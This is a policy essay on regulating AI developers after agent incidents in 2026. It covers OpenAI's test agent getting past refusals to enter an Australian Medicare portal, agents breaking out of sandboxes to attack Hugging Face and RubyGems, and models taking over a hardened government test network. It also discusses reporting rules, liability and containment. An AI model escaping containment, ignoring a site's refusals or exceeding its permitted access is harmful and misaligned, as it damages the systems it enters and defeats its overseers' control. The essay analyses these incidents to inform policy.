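Under Practice 8 of the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, a developer should notify every party whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those used only to reach another target. According to the National Law Review, the developer should also give those parties' incident responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the testing firms and infrastructure providers involved. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Attaching a timeline and transcript might have saved the agency some of the two days it spent on validation.

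Practice 9 covers reporting to governments. The developer first meets its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, then voluntarily shares control incidents and near-misses with specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because other developers can learn little about preventing a repeat from a description of the damaged system alone.

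Under Practice 10, the developer shares details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. That leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, and OpenAI's record this year shows how a developer can use that discretion. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. It also acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

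*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI introduced a process for its employees to flag unexpected behaviour and published six cases. This is an improvement, but the company's own teams still investigate each case. Companies in general decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

OpenAI now promises to notify an affected organisation as soon as it is confident something has happened, but has not committed to a deadline. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He supports common standards, with each government setting its own deadline. Singapore has asked the major AI companies to share details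 immediately. A first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both kinds of government, so their differences don't seem a good reason to wait.

### Near-misses

Reporting near-misses can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. OpenAI's agents had been misusing its package service for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recognised the significance of the misuse and reported it, other developers could have checked their own similar services.

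Aviation offers a model for incident reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days. The regulator loses some chances to punish people, but it learns about errors that nobody else saw. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pilot usually knows a near-miss has occurred, whereas a developer may have to search millions of transcripts to find one.

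The main objection to requiring reports of near-misses is the likely number of them. If a developer found 2,000 near-misses a month, and each took an hour to write up and half an hour for an official to read, the developer would spend 2,000 hours a month on the reports and the agency 1,000. The agency would need more than six full-time officials for that one company, and most of the reports would describe the same few faults.

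Developers could instead send a monthly summary that groups near-misses by cause, and report immediately only if the same weakness probably exists at other organisations. Under that rule, 500 agents that tried the same blocked website would take up one line of the summary, but developers would have to call about a flaw in widely used sandbox software the same day.

Parnes argues in TechRadar that companies that use agents should publish their near-misses, because only they have a record of what agents do inside their systems. Few will do so under their own names, so an anonymous channel would probably collect more reports.

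### One place to report

A developer in San Francisco can't be expected to know which Australian office handles which website. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would in future go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of government hear about an incident. That is sensible for a company with a large legal department, but a small operator might not know which offices to contact.

Australian businesses already have to report some cyber incidents to several regulators. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, has called for one online portal. Security software could then send reports to the relevant agencies automatically, according to iTnews' *Business needs single cyber incident report portal*. Participants at NIST's May workshop wanted common formats for incident reports, according to ExecutiveGov. Without them, each agency behind the portal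 would still have to ask for its own version of the report.

A single reporting address can also fail. In September 2025, the Australian telecoms company Optus emailed the government about a fault that had stopped emergency calls. It used an address that officials had retired a week earlier, and nobody read the messages for more than a day. According to Muzaffar (2025), in *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails*, the first email mentioned 10 failed calls, when more than 600 had failed and three people died. Officials blamed Optus because they had told it about the new address. But an automatic reply from the old address, giving a telephone number, would have been easy to set up.

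The same case shows that early reports can mislead. Officials who read "10 calls" might reasonably have concluded that the incident wasn't urgent. A first notice should therefore state what the sender hasn't yet checked, and the recipient should call back within hours to ask about it.

CISA has had trouble with its own reporting channels. In May 2026, a researcher who had found CISA's cloud keys in a public repository sent nine emails that went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem from a journalist. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that in July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to keep reports of weaknesses separate from customer support and to acknowledge them within two or three business days. Services Australia met that limit when it found OpenAI's email on the next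 business day. The limit suits a weakness that nobody has used yet, but a report of a break-in needs a faster reply.

A national contact point would need a duty officer at night and the authority to wake staff at the affected agency. It should also let the developer know who has received the report. If the developer must notify the victim too, a single missed email won't keep the warning from reaching them.

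### Protection for those who report

A company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible if a regulator or court could use its report against it. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 limits how officials may use and share a business's report of a ransom payment, and has a separate section on when the information is admissible against that business (Australian Government, 2024). The American critical infrastructure law stops regulators from basing an enforcement case solely on a report that the law required.

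These laws protect the report but don't excuse the conduct it describes, so investigators can still use the same facts if they find them in server logs. That seems the right balance for agents too, because full immunity would let a careless developer escape the consequences of a break-in just by reporting it. HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time. Ministers should say which penalties, and whether a company that reports on time after ignoring earlier warnings would qualify.

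CISA and its partners also recommend promising researchers that their good-faith work is authorised under anti-hacking laws. OpenAI sent its notice through a channel meant for these researchers. Governments should make clear that an unauthorised break-in by a company's own agent doesn't become authorised research when the company reports it through that channel.

Employees need protection too, since they may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who handle safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who disagreed with OpenAI's decision about the German wiki might have used such a channel, but might not have been protected for reporting something so minor to the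 authorities.

### Too many reports, or too much detail

Compliance reporting pulls scarce staff away from responding to incidents. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has conceded this in a review of its own strategy, as geomastery points out in *a harder target*, an essay on the country's cyber policy. The burden is heaviest in the first few days, which is also when a short reporting deadline falls.

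A national strategy should require very little in the first report. Within 72 hours, OpenAI could have given the name of the portal, the date, what the agent appeared to have accessed, whether it had stopped, and a telephone number. An engineer could write that in half an hour. The agency will eventually need the cause and the full list of files, but it can start checking its server without them.

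If OpenAI had publicly described the portal's weakness on 11 August, criminals could have used it before Services Australia knew about it. The portal was an old system, and the minister has since asked officials to move its data to a better-protected site. A confidential warning to Services Australia would not have created the same risk, so concern about publishing the weakness can't justify waiting 30 days to tell the agency.

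A central collection of unfixed security flaws would attract hackers, so the developer could send technical details only to the victim and the national cyber agency. It could give an AI regulator a description of the agent's behaviour, because officials can study why agents ignore refusals without having working instructions for breaking into a health portal.

Publication can't wait indefinitely, either. The tabled messages show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials may want a delay to prepare a minister as well as to repair a server. When OpenAI publishes findings from its review, it names an affected organisation only if that organisation agrees, and otherwise gives a general account. That is fair to a small business, but a public body that holds citizens' data has a weaker claim to anonymity. A rule could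 require it to disclose the incident once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period if the repair isn't finished by then.

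## What can a government compel developers and operators to do?

Nobody has penalised OpenAI for the Medicare break-in. The Australian Federal Police received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. When reporters asked the prime minister whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he didn't answer directly. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law when it got into the data.

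A government that wants a different result next time has eight main instruments. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Before or after harm | What it needs in order to work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Before | Companies willing to follow it | The US practices of October 2026 |
| Contract conditions | Suppliers to government | Before, with penalties after | A supplier that needs the contract | The bond for US companies that hack foreign criminals |
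| Directives | Public bodies | Before | Money and staff | Australia's advisory on frontier AI |
| Infrastructure duties | Operators of power, water and other essential services | Both | A clear list of who is covered, and inspectors | Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act |
| Independent testing | Developers | Mostly before | Access to models, and skilled testers | The European Commission's power to evaluate models |
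| Civil liability | Whoever carelessly causes harm | After | A victim who can identify the culprit, and a standard of care | Ohio's safe harbour for businesses with good security |
| Market restrictions and fines | Companies that sell in the market | Both | Investigators, and a law that covers the conduct | The EU's AI Act |
| Criminal law | Companies and individuals | After | Proof, usually of intent or knowledge | Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery |

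The order is only approximate. A large damages award can cost a company more than a fine, and losing a contract can cost it more than either if the government is its main customer.

### Guidance, contracts and orders to officials

Johnson reports that the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, but developers don't have to follow them. They can, for example, disregard the agencies' caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. Earlier that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that relying almost entirely on AI for this had become industry practice.

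Contracts can turn the same advice into an obligation, as the bond does in the American programme for hacking foreign criminals. But a contract normally covers what the government is buying, and nobody had bought the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal. A government could add conditions on how a supplier runs its own tests, but the supplier would probably accept them only if it needed the contract more than the government needed its models.

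Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended a similar bargain in a letter to the prime minister on 12 October. Companies could train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This condition would give the government no leverage over companies that train their models elsewhere.

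Ministers can order their own agencies to act without new legislation or negotiation. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* told Australian agencies to fix the basics before buying frontier models, and warns of a "vulnerability storm" as AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. Agencies have to follow it, but an order doesn't supply the staff or money to do so. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that the Australian government's rapid review followed findings that security at the agency holding sensitive records fell short of current best practice.

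### Duties on infrastructure

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers private companies as well as public bodies. It requires many operators of essential services to manage their risks and report cyber incidents, and it lets the government direct an operator to act during a serious incident. Most of these duties fall on the organisations that an agent might attack, so they do little to constrain the company responsible for the agent.

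Lawmakers could extend the Act to developers. Before parliament passed the 2024 reforms, *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of proposals on the bills, recommended adding AI systems, models and their infrastructure to the Act's definition of a critical data asset. It also called for a clearer definition of "serious deficiencies" in an operator's risk planning, so that the term would cover risks from AI. Extending the Act would make use of existing inspectors and penalties. However, infrastructure law mainly protects services that the public depends on, and an AI developer can keep its own service running while one of its agents breaks into somebody else's.

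geomastery argues that a mandate puts the cost on small operators, who are least able to bear it. It would prefer that the government supply automated defences and accept liability if they take a treatment plant offline. That makes sense for a rural water utility, which didn't choose the risk and can't put a price on it, but it doesn't justify exempting a large AI developer, which creates the risk and can afford to contain it.

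Australia also set up a Cyber Incident Review Board in May 2026 to conduct no-fault reviews of significant incidents and make recommendations (Department of Home Affairs, *Cyber Incident Review Board established*, 2026). Staff may be franker with investigators who can't punish their employer. The board would be a good place to examine how an agent escaped containment, but another body would have to make the company fix the cause.

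### Letting outsiders in

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to see the models it tests. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in the UK's rules. The other gaps include having no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no enforceable containment during training and internal use, and no power to stop a dangerous system. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but companies can decline the offer.

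The Australian committee goes further in its final report. It wants evaluators to work inside the leading developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

Giving evaluators access inside the company suits this problem better than having them test only the finished model. An evaluator who saw only Claude would have learned a good deal about how it behaves, but nothing about the internet connection that Anthropic's testing partner had left open. Someone working inside the company could have asked who had checked the machines. Evaluators who spend years beside a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions, so rotating them would help.

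Finding enough evaluators may be harder than passing the law. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the capable professionals were in the government's plan and how anyone would know they could do the job. The society represents technology workers and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because developers want to hire the same people who can test frontier models.

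### Liability and a safe harbour

Under civil liability, victims can sue a company to make it pay for harm caused by its carelessness. This gives companies a financial reason to be careful beforehand, without requiring officials to inspect anything. The main difficulty is deciding how much care to require.

Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official who is now a partner at the investment firm Paladin Capital, would define in advance when a company is liable for harmful errors. At a discussion reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, he said that making companies answer for every such error "will kill off software development". He proposed a safe harbour instead, under which a company would be liable for a bad outcome unless it had taken certain basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source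 package.

Since 2018, Ohio has let businesses that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, use that as a defence if they are sued over a data breach.

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks Knake's scheme may be hard to carry out. Companies have decades of practice at guarding against conventional breaches, but with AI an outsider can trick code running inside a company's own data centre. A law would have to define liabilities and specify which hardware and software complied, while the threat was still changing. Josephine Wolff of Tufts University added that even listing all the code on an organisation's computers is very hard, and without that list a company can't easily show that all its software was up to date.

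The summer's break-ins support both of them. If the law had required developers to confirm, before each hacking test, that the test machines had no direct connection to the internet, Anthropic would have broken the rule and its victims could have sued. OpenAI, whose agents went online indirectly, would have complied, and Hugging Face might have had no claim. Lawmakers could now extend the rule to indirect connections, but agents will probably find something else it doesn't cover.

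A safe harbour would therefore need frequent revision, and it shouldn't protect a company that has ignored a specific warning. For example, OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after its agents had already misused the package service, and following a general checklist would be a poor excuse for what happened next.

Liability also depends on victims knowing whom to sue. Suppose a break-in costs the victim €400,000, and a better sandbox would cost the developer €60,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 25% to 5%. The sandbox would prevent €80,000 of expected harm a year, so a developer that always had to pay for the harm would buy it. If victims traced only half of the break-ins to the developer, the sandbox would save it €40,000 a year in expected damages, less than the sandbox costs, and the developer might not buy it. Services Australia never noticed the agent in its portal,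 so without a duty to report there might have been nobody to bring a claim.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require a victim to prove carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to their property and loss of their private data, so a company like Hugging Face would still have to rely on ordinary negligence or contract law.

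### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion. The AI Act allows fines for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended an agent to break in.

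The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. This is sensible because researchers often need to study a model's dangers before anyone knows how to control them. The exclusion fits OpenAI's experimental models well, but it would be a weaker defence for any test of a model that customers were already using.

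The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as something a company sets out to do, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic believed they were running simulations, so their tests don't seem to fit that description, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Medicare case looks different because OpenAI had asked its model to research a question on the live internet. A lawyer could plausibly call that real-world testing, even though nobody had planned for the agent to get around the portal's refusals.

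The Commission could also rely on the duties that apply to the companies' released models. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and keep the models secure. An escape during a test could be evidence of how well a company meets these duties, even if the test itself was exempt.

If the companies win the argument, the EU's powers over AI will be among the strongest in the world but will apply only once a model goes on sale. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before that point. A country writing its own law can avoid this problem by naming internal testing in it. The first of Australia's proposed obligations covers "all stages of development and deployment".

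### Consumer protection in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on a much older law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

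The FTC can already treat a company's misleading promise as deceptive without a new law from Congress, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. It could do so if a developer told customers that it tested its models in secure isolation when it did not.

The word "consumer" fits this case poorly because the agents broke into companies and government websites. The FTC would have to connect those break-ins to people who buy AI products or whose data was at risk. It also usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It can get an order setting out what the company must do from then on, and fines if the company disobeys. In past data security cases, these orders have often lasted twenty years and required regular outside assessments, so one could do more for containment than a single fine. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes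 to how it designs its models.

### Why an agent's break-in may not be a crime

Legislators wrote computer crime laws with human hackers in mind. The main American statute punishes someone who "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Australia's Criminal Code has much the same requirements for restricted data.

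A criminal who runs an attack with ARTEX intends the break-in and knows he has no permission, so none of this helps him. But when an agent breaks in uninstructed, its operator may not have intended it and may not find out for weeks. A court can't convict the model. A company can commit a crime through its employees, but no employee at OpenAI entered the Medicare portal or told an agent to.

Prosecutors might argue that a company that restarts a test after one escape must know another is likely. That sounds more like recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) than intent. American law punishes an intruder for recklessly causing damage only if the intruder meant to get in, so a company could be quite careless with a hacking agent without violating the statute.

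The Australian review suggests a way round this. One option it wants officials to consider is a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the break-in or knew about it.

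Australia has used the same approach against bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The bribery is itself a crime committed by a person. Because an AI agent commits no crime, the new offence would have to depend on whether the agent's conduct was "harmful", which would need a careful definition.

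The known cases show how much would depend on what counts as reasonable or harmful. Anthropic had not checked that its test machines were offline, and it would struggle to call that reasonable. OpenAI had tested its sandbox but carried on after a warning, so a court could rule either way. The Medicare break-in did so little damage that it might not count as harmful, and Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether it would have breached the proposed laws, Bot Mutiny reports.

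The wording also covers only the company that developed the model. If a business gave an agent that was working properly unrestricted access to its payroll and ignored the alarms, the developer could be questioned but not the business. The law would also have to deal with developers that publish their models' weights and can't intervene once someone else removes the safeguards.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Fines based on turnover, like the EU's, partly address this problem. Personal liability would get executives' attention more reliably, but it could also discourage them from asking questions that might reveal problems, unless the offence covered failing to ask.

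### What Australia has decided

The government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations but kept the findings secret, which Albanese attributed to national security. The *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, included whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. The recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law suggests that officials doubted they were, but the public can't read their reasons.

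Several of the review's recommendations concern the government itself, including AI training for agency staff, stronger basic defences and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet, according to EconoTimes. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans should examine how AI affects the hazards those plans cover, and report by the end of 2026. The AI Safety Institute should work out what capacity it needs for research and testing. The review also urges the government to encourage frontier AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia.

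On 10 November, ministers also announced that they would legislate six obligations for these companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage the serious risks of their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
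5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the new requirements. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes the regulator as already established, but ministers have only promised one. The table separates ministers' commitments from the measures they have agreed to consider.

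| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Six obligations | The government says it will legislate; bill planned for 2027 | Which companies count as "frontier", what a "serious risk" is, when the duties start |
| Safety regulator | The government says it will propose one | Its powers, and the size of the "significant penalties" |
| Independent evaluation | Promised as one of the six obligations | What evaluators may see, and how to protect trade secrets |
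| Protection for companies that report | Officials will explore it | Whether the law will include it |
| Penalties for directors | Not announced | Whether there will be any |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Officials will consider it | Whether there will be one at all |

How the law defines a frontier company may matter more than the penalties. Some other jurisdictions use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to check but could become outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities from less. A definition based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone would have to test the model to know whether the law applied.

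The obligations also don't cover most operators. Piper Alderman points out that they aren't directed at ordinary organisations that use AI. A company that misuses a rented agent would be subject only to the privacy, employment or infrastructure law that already applies to it. This is a reasonable first step, since the incidents that prompted the review came from a developer. But the ministry with the badly configured payment agent, or a private firm that copied its mistakes, would have no new reason to fix the configuration.

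The committee's final report gives ministers some detail, including a proposed rule that regulators couldn't penalise a company based on reports it was required to make. The report's recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

### The case for voluntary rules

As recently as April 2026, Australia's ministers expected to manage without new AI laws of this kind. They planned for "established laws" to "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks (Australian Government, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). There are good arguments for that position.

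One advantage of guidance over legislation is speed. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, while Australia's bill will not reach parliament before 2027. Agencies can also revise guidance within weeks if it proves wrong. Mickens's doubts about the safe harbour apply to any statute that tries to describe good security in detail.

The need to attract investment can also limit what a government compels developers to do. Australia wants AI companies to build data centres there, and OpenAI is already involved in a very large one on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Threatening executives with prison could put companies off, according to the HeadTopics report on the security review. Anna-Maria Arabia, who has been named head of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy,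 supports the new standards but told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. On her view, Australia would lose influence over developers if it drove them away.

EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes a "stress test" in which 64 specialists from universities, law firms and AI labs assessed Australia's laws against five threats from AI. The vast majority found the laws inadequate for all five. Greg Sadler, the report's lead author, said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices, but that no one was in charge of the risks from general-purpose models. He compared making businesses manage risks that developers had created to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

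This is a press release about an opinion survey, and the specialists answered almost a year before the Medicare break-in, so their answers don't show that a new law would have prevented it. But Sadler was right about the gap, because in June 2026 no Australian regulator was responsible for checking how OpenAI ran its tests.

The argument that rules deter investment is weaker for some duties than for others. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, and OpenAI has offered to work with the government on the legislation. A company seems unlikely to cancel a data centre over a rule it says it supports. Prison sentences for directors might deter investment, but ministers have not proposed them. Albanese argues that a lack of rules is the real threat to investment, because without them the public will turn against the companies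 and their data centres.

A statute can also leave technical detail to rules, which ministers can change more easily. Australia did this with its Cyber Security Act, as Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* explains. Parliament passed the main duties in late 2024, and the government then consulted on six sets of rules, including security standards for smart devices, with exemptions and a timetable. An AI law could require developers to contain their agents during tests and leave the regulator to specify how.

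The Australian government may still decide that further intervention is unnecessary if companies improve by themselves. Such improvement is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their controls after the summer. But ministers would need a right to inspect the companies to find out whether the new controls worked and whether other developers had followed.

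## What can a country do about agents built and run abroad?

Australia's minister for government services said officials couldn't be sure what OpenAI's agent had done in the Medicare portal until they held a technical meeting with the company on 22 September 2026, twelve days after its email (*Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI*, a Vietnamese news report in Báo Quảng Ninh). The Australian government owned the portal, but OpenAI, an American company, held the record of the agent's steps and employed the people who could explain them.

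Most governments would be in the same position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. The fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries.

A country's law can cover a foreign developer and still be hard to enforce. Australia's computer crime offences extend to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, but Australian police can't search an office in San Francisco. A regulator will also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no customers, staff or assets in Australia, even though the company's agent can still reach Australian websites.

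### Containment without a leading model

Woodward and Rogoyski's August paper, written at the University of Surrey, is mainly about access to advanced models. They argue that this access is becoming part of national cyber defence, that the developers' home states can withdraw it, and that only a few countries could build a substitute.

They also argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain agents, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a leading model. They want governments to treat containment as a core skill of national cyber security. It involves narrow credentials, divided networks, permissions that staff can revoke, and enough monitoring to detect a runaway process from inside the organisation.

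Their main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that OpenAI hadn't reliably enforced any boundaries. They dislike the word "rogue" because it moves responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They also cite Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the openly released model Kimi K3. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

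Another part of their case quickly became dated. In August they wrote that AI did not yet create access where an organisation's basic security was sound. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network, though with no defenders present and some help from a setup error. The argument for containment still holds, because a more capable agent can do more damage if it gets out.

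Their account of the cause fits the Hugging Face case better than the Medicare one. In July, OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, but the agent in June was only looking up spending on medicines. That agent also needed information from the web, so cutting it off from the internet would have defeated the purpose of the test. Only OpenAI could have given it stored copies of web pages instead, as the company now does for high-risk work, or had the harness stop the run when a website refused a request.

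### When the victim runs no agent

No agent belonging to Services Australia was involved in the Medicare break-in. The same is true of the Philadelphia police and the companies that Google's model entered, so advice to contain their own agents would not have helped any of them.

Some of Woodward and Rogoyski's recommended measures protect any system, though. Keeping the portal separate from the main Medicare system probably protected patients' records. Better monitoring might have caught the intrusion in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. His deputy compared the portal's protection to a fence that wasn't very high. Officials have since closed the portal, according to Báo Quảng Ninh.

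Woodward and Rogoyski are right that an organisation doesn't need a leading model to contain an agent. But in these cases, a foreign developer needed to contain the agent. A country can strengthen its own systems without outside help, but it needs other means to influence that developer.

### What export controls reach

The United States began tightening controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies in the top tier. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, but the legal powers behind it remained.

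The Commerce Department used those powers on 12 June 2026. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those working legally in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July international users regained access to the more widely used of the two models.

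Allies had no warning and at first no exemption. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the duty applied to the model's supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the episode might be an aberration, but think governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. Even defenders' access to models depends on foreign decisions. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, that same month Anthropic had widened early access to another restricted model, Mythos Preview, to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries.

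OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal six days after the Commerce Department's letter. The export controls limited who abroad could use certain American models, but not what an American company's test agent could do to a foreign website. A country without its own developers therefore faces both the loss of access to American models and the risk of stray agents. Reducing dependence on American models, as Carnegie Europe urges, addresses the first problem but may do nothing about the second.

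### Six remedies compared

The table shows how each remedy would apply to the Medicare case, in which OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in and another 30 to report it.

| Remedy | What it would have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Could have removed most of the 30-day wait | A regulator; some developers may stay away |
| Agreements with developers | The warning reaches a duty officer, and the evidence arrives sooner | Staff time and a desk that is open all night |
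| Cooperation between cyber agencies | Australia might have heard in August, if OpenAI had told an American agency | Low, since the agencies already work together |
| Mutual legal assistance | Nothing, because police opened no investigation | Months of work for each case |
| Local data centres | Nothing, unless the test had run in one | Nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt site, much of it private money |
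| A national model | Nothing | A few million dollars to adapt an open model; over $1 billion to train a leading one |

None of the six would clearly have shortened the 54 days, although an independent evaluator working inside OpenAI might have, if market access had required one.

Australia has chosen to regulate foreign developers through access to its market. Piper Alderman reports that the planned obligations would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The government wouldn't need a foreign court to enforce them if it could restrict a company's sales in Australia. But this puts no pressure on a developer that isn't interested in Australian customers.

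Countries with small markets also have less to withhold. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* looks at what Australia could offer the United States, including critical minerals, computing infrastructure and skill in checking AI systems, in return for secure access to AI. It finds that none of these yet gives Australia the leverage it needs, though targeted investment could change that.

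Suppose a developer makes €10 million a year in a small country, and complying with the country's rules would cost it €15 million. The developer would do better to leave. If ten such countries adopted the same rules and accepted the same tests, the developer could make €100 million a year by complying, at roughly the same cost. A small country may therefore gain more by copying its neighbours' rules than by writing better ones.

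A duty to report is much less burdensome than outside testing, so a country needs less leverage to impose it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome such a duty, according to the Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in Computertrends.

**Agreements with developers** could be in place within weeks. They would set up the round-the-clock contacts described earlier and commit the developer to preserving its logs and sharing them within a set time. OpenAI was willing to talk when it first emailed Services Australia, offering a briefing and evidence, but the technical meeting didn't take place until eleven days after staff had read the offer.

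The weakness is that the developer still decides when to first contact the government, and the government hears only the developer's account. European officials have a similar problem, despite having a law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation. The voluntary investigations that followed some of the incidents were limited and left important questions open. An agreement could address this by letting an AI safety institute check the logs, if necessary the one in the developer's own country.

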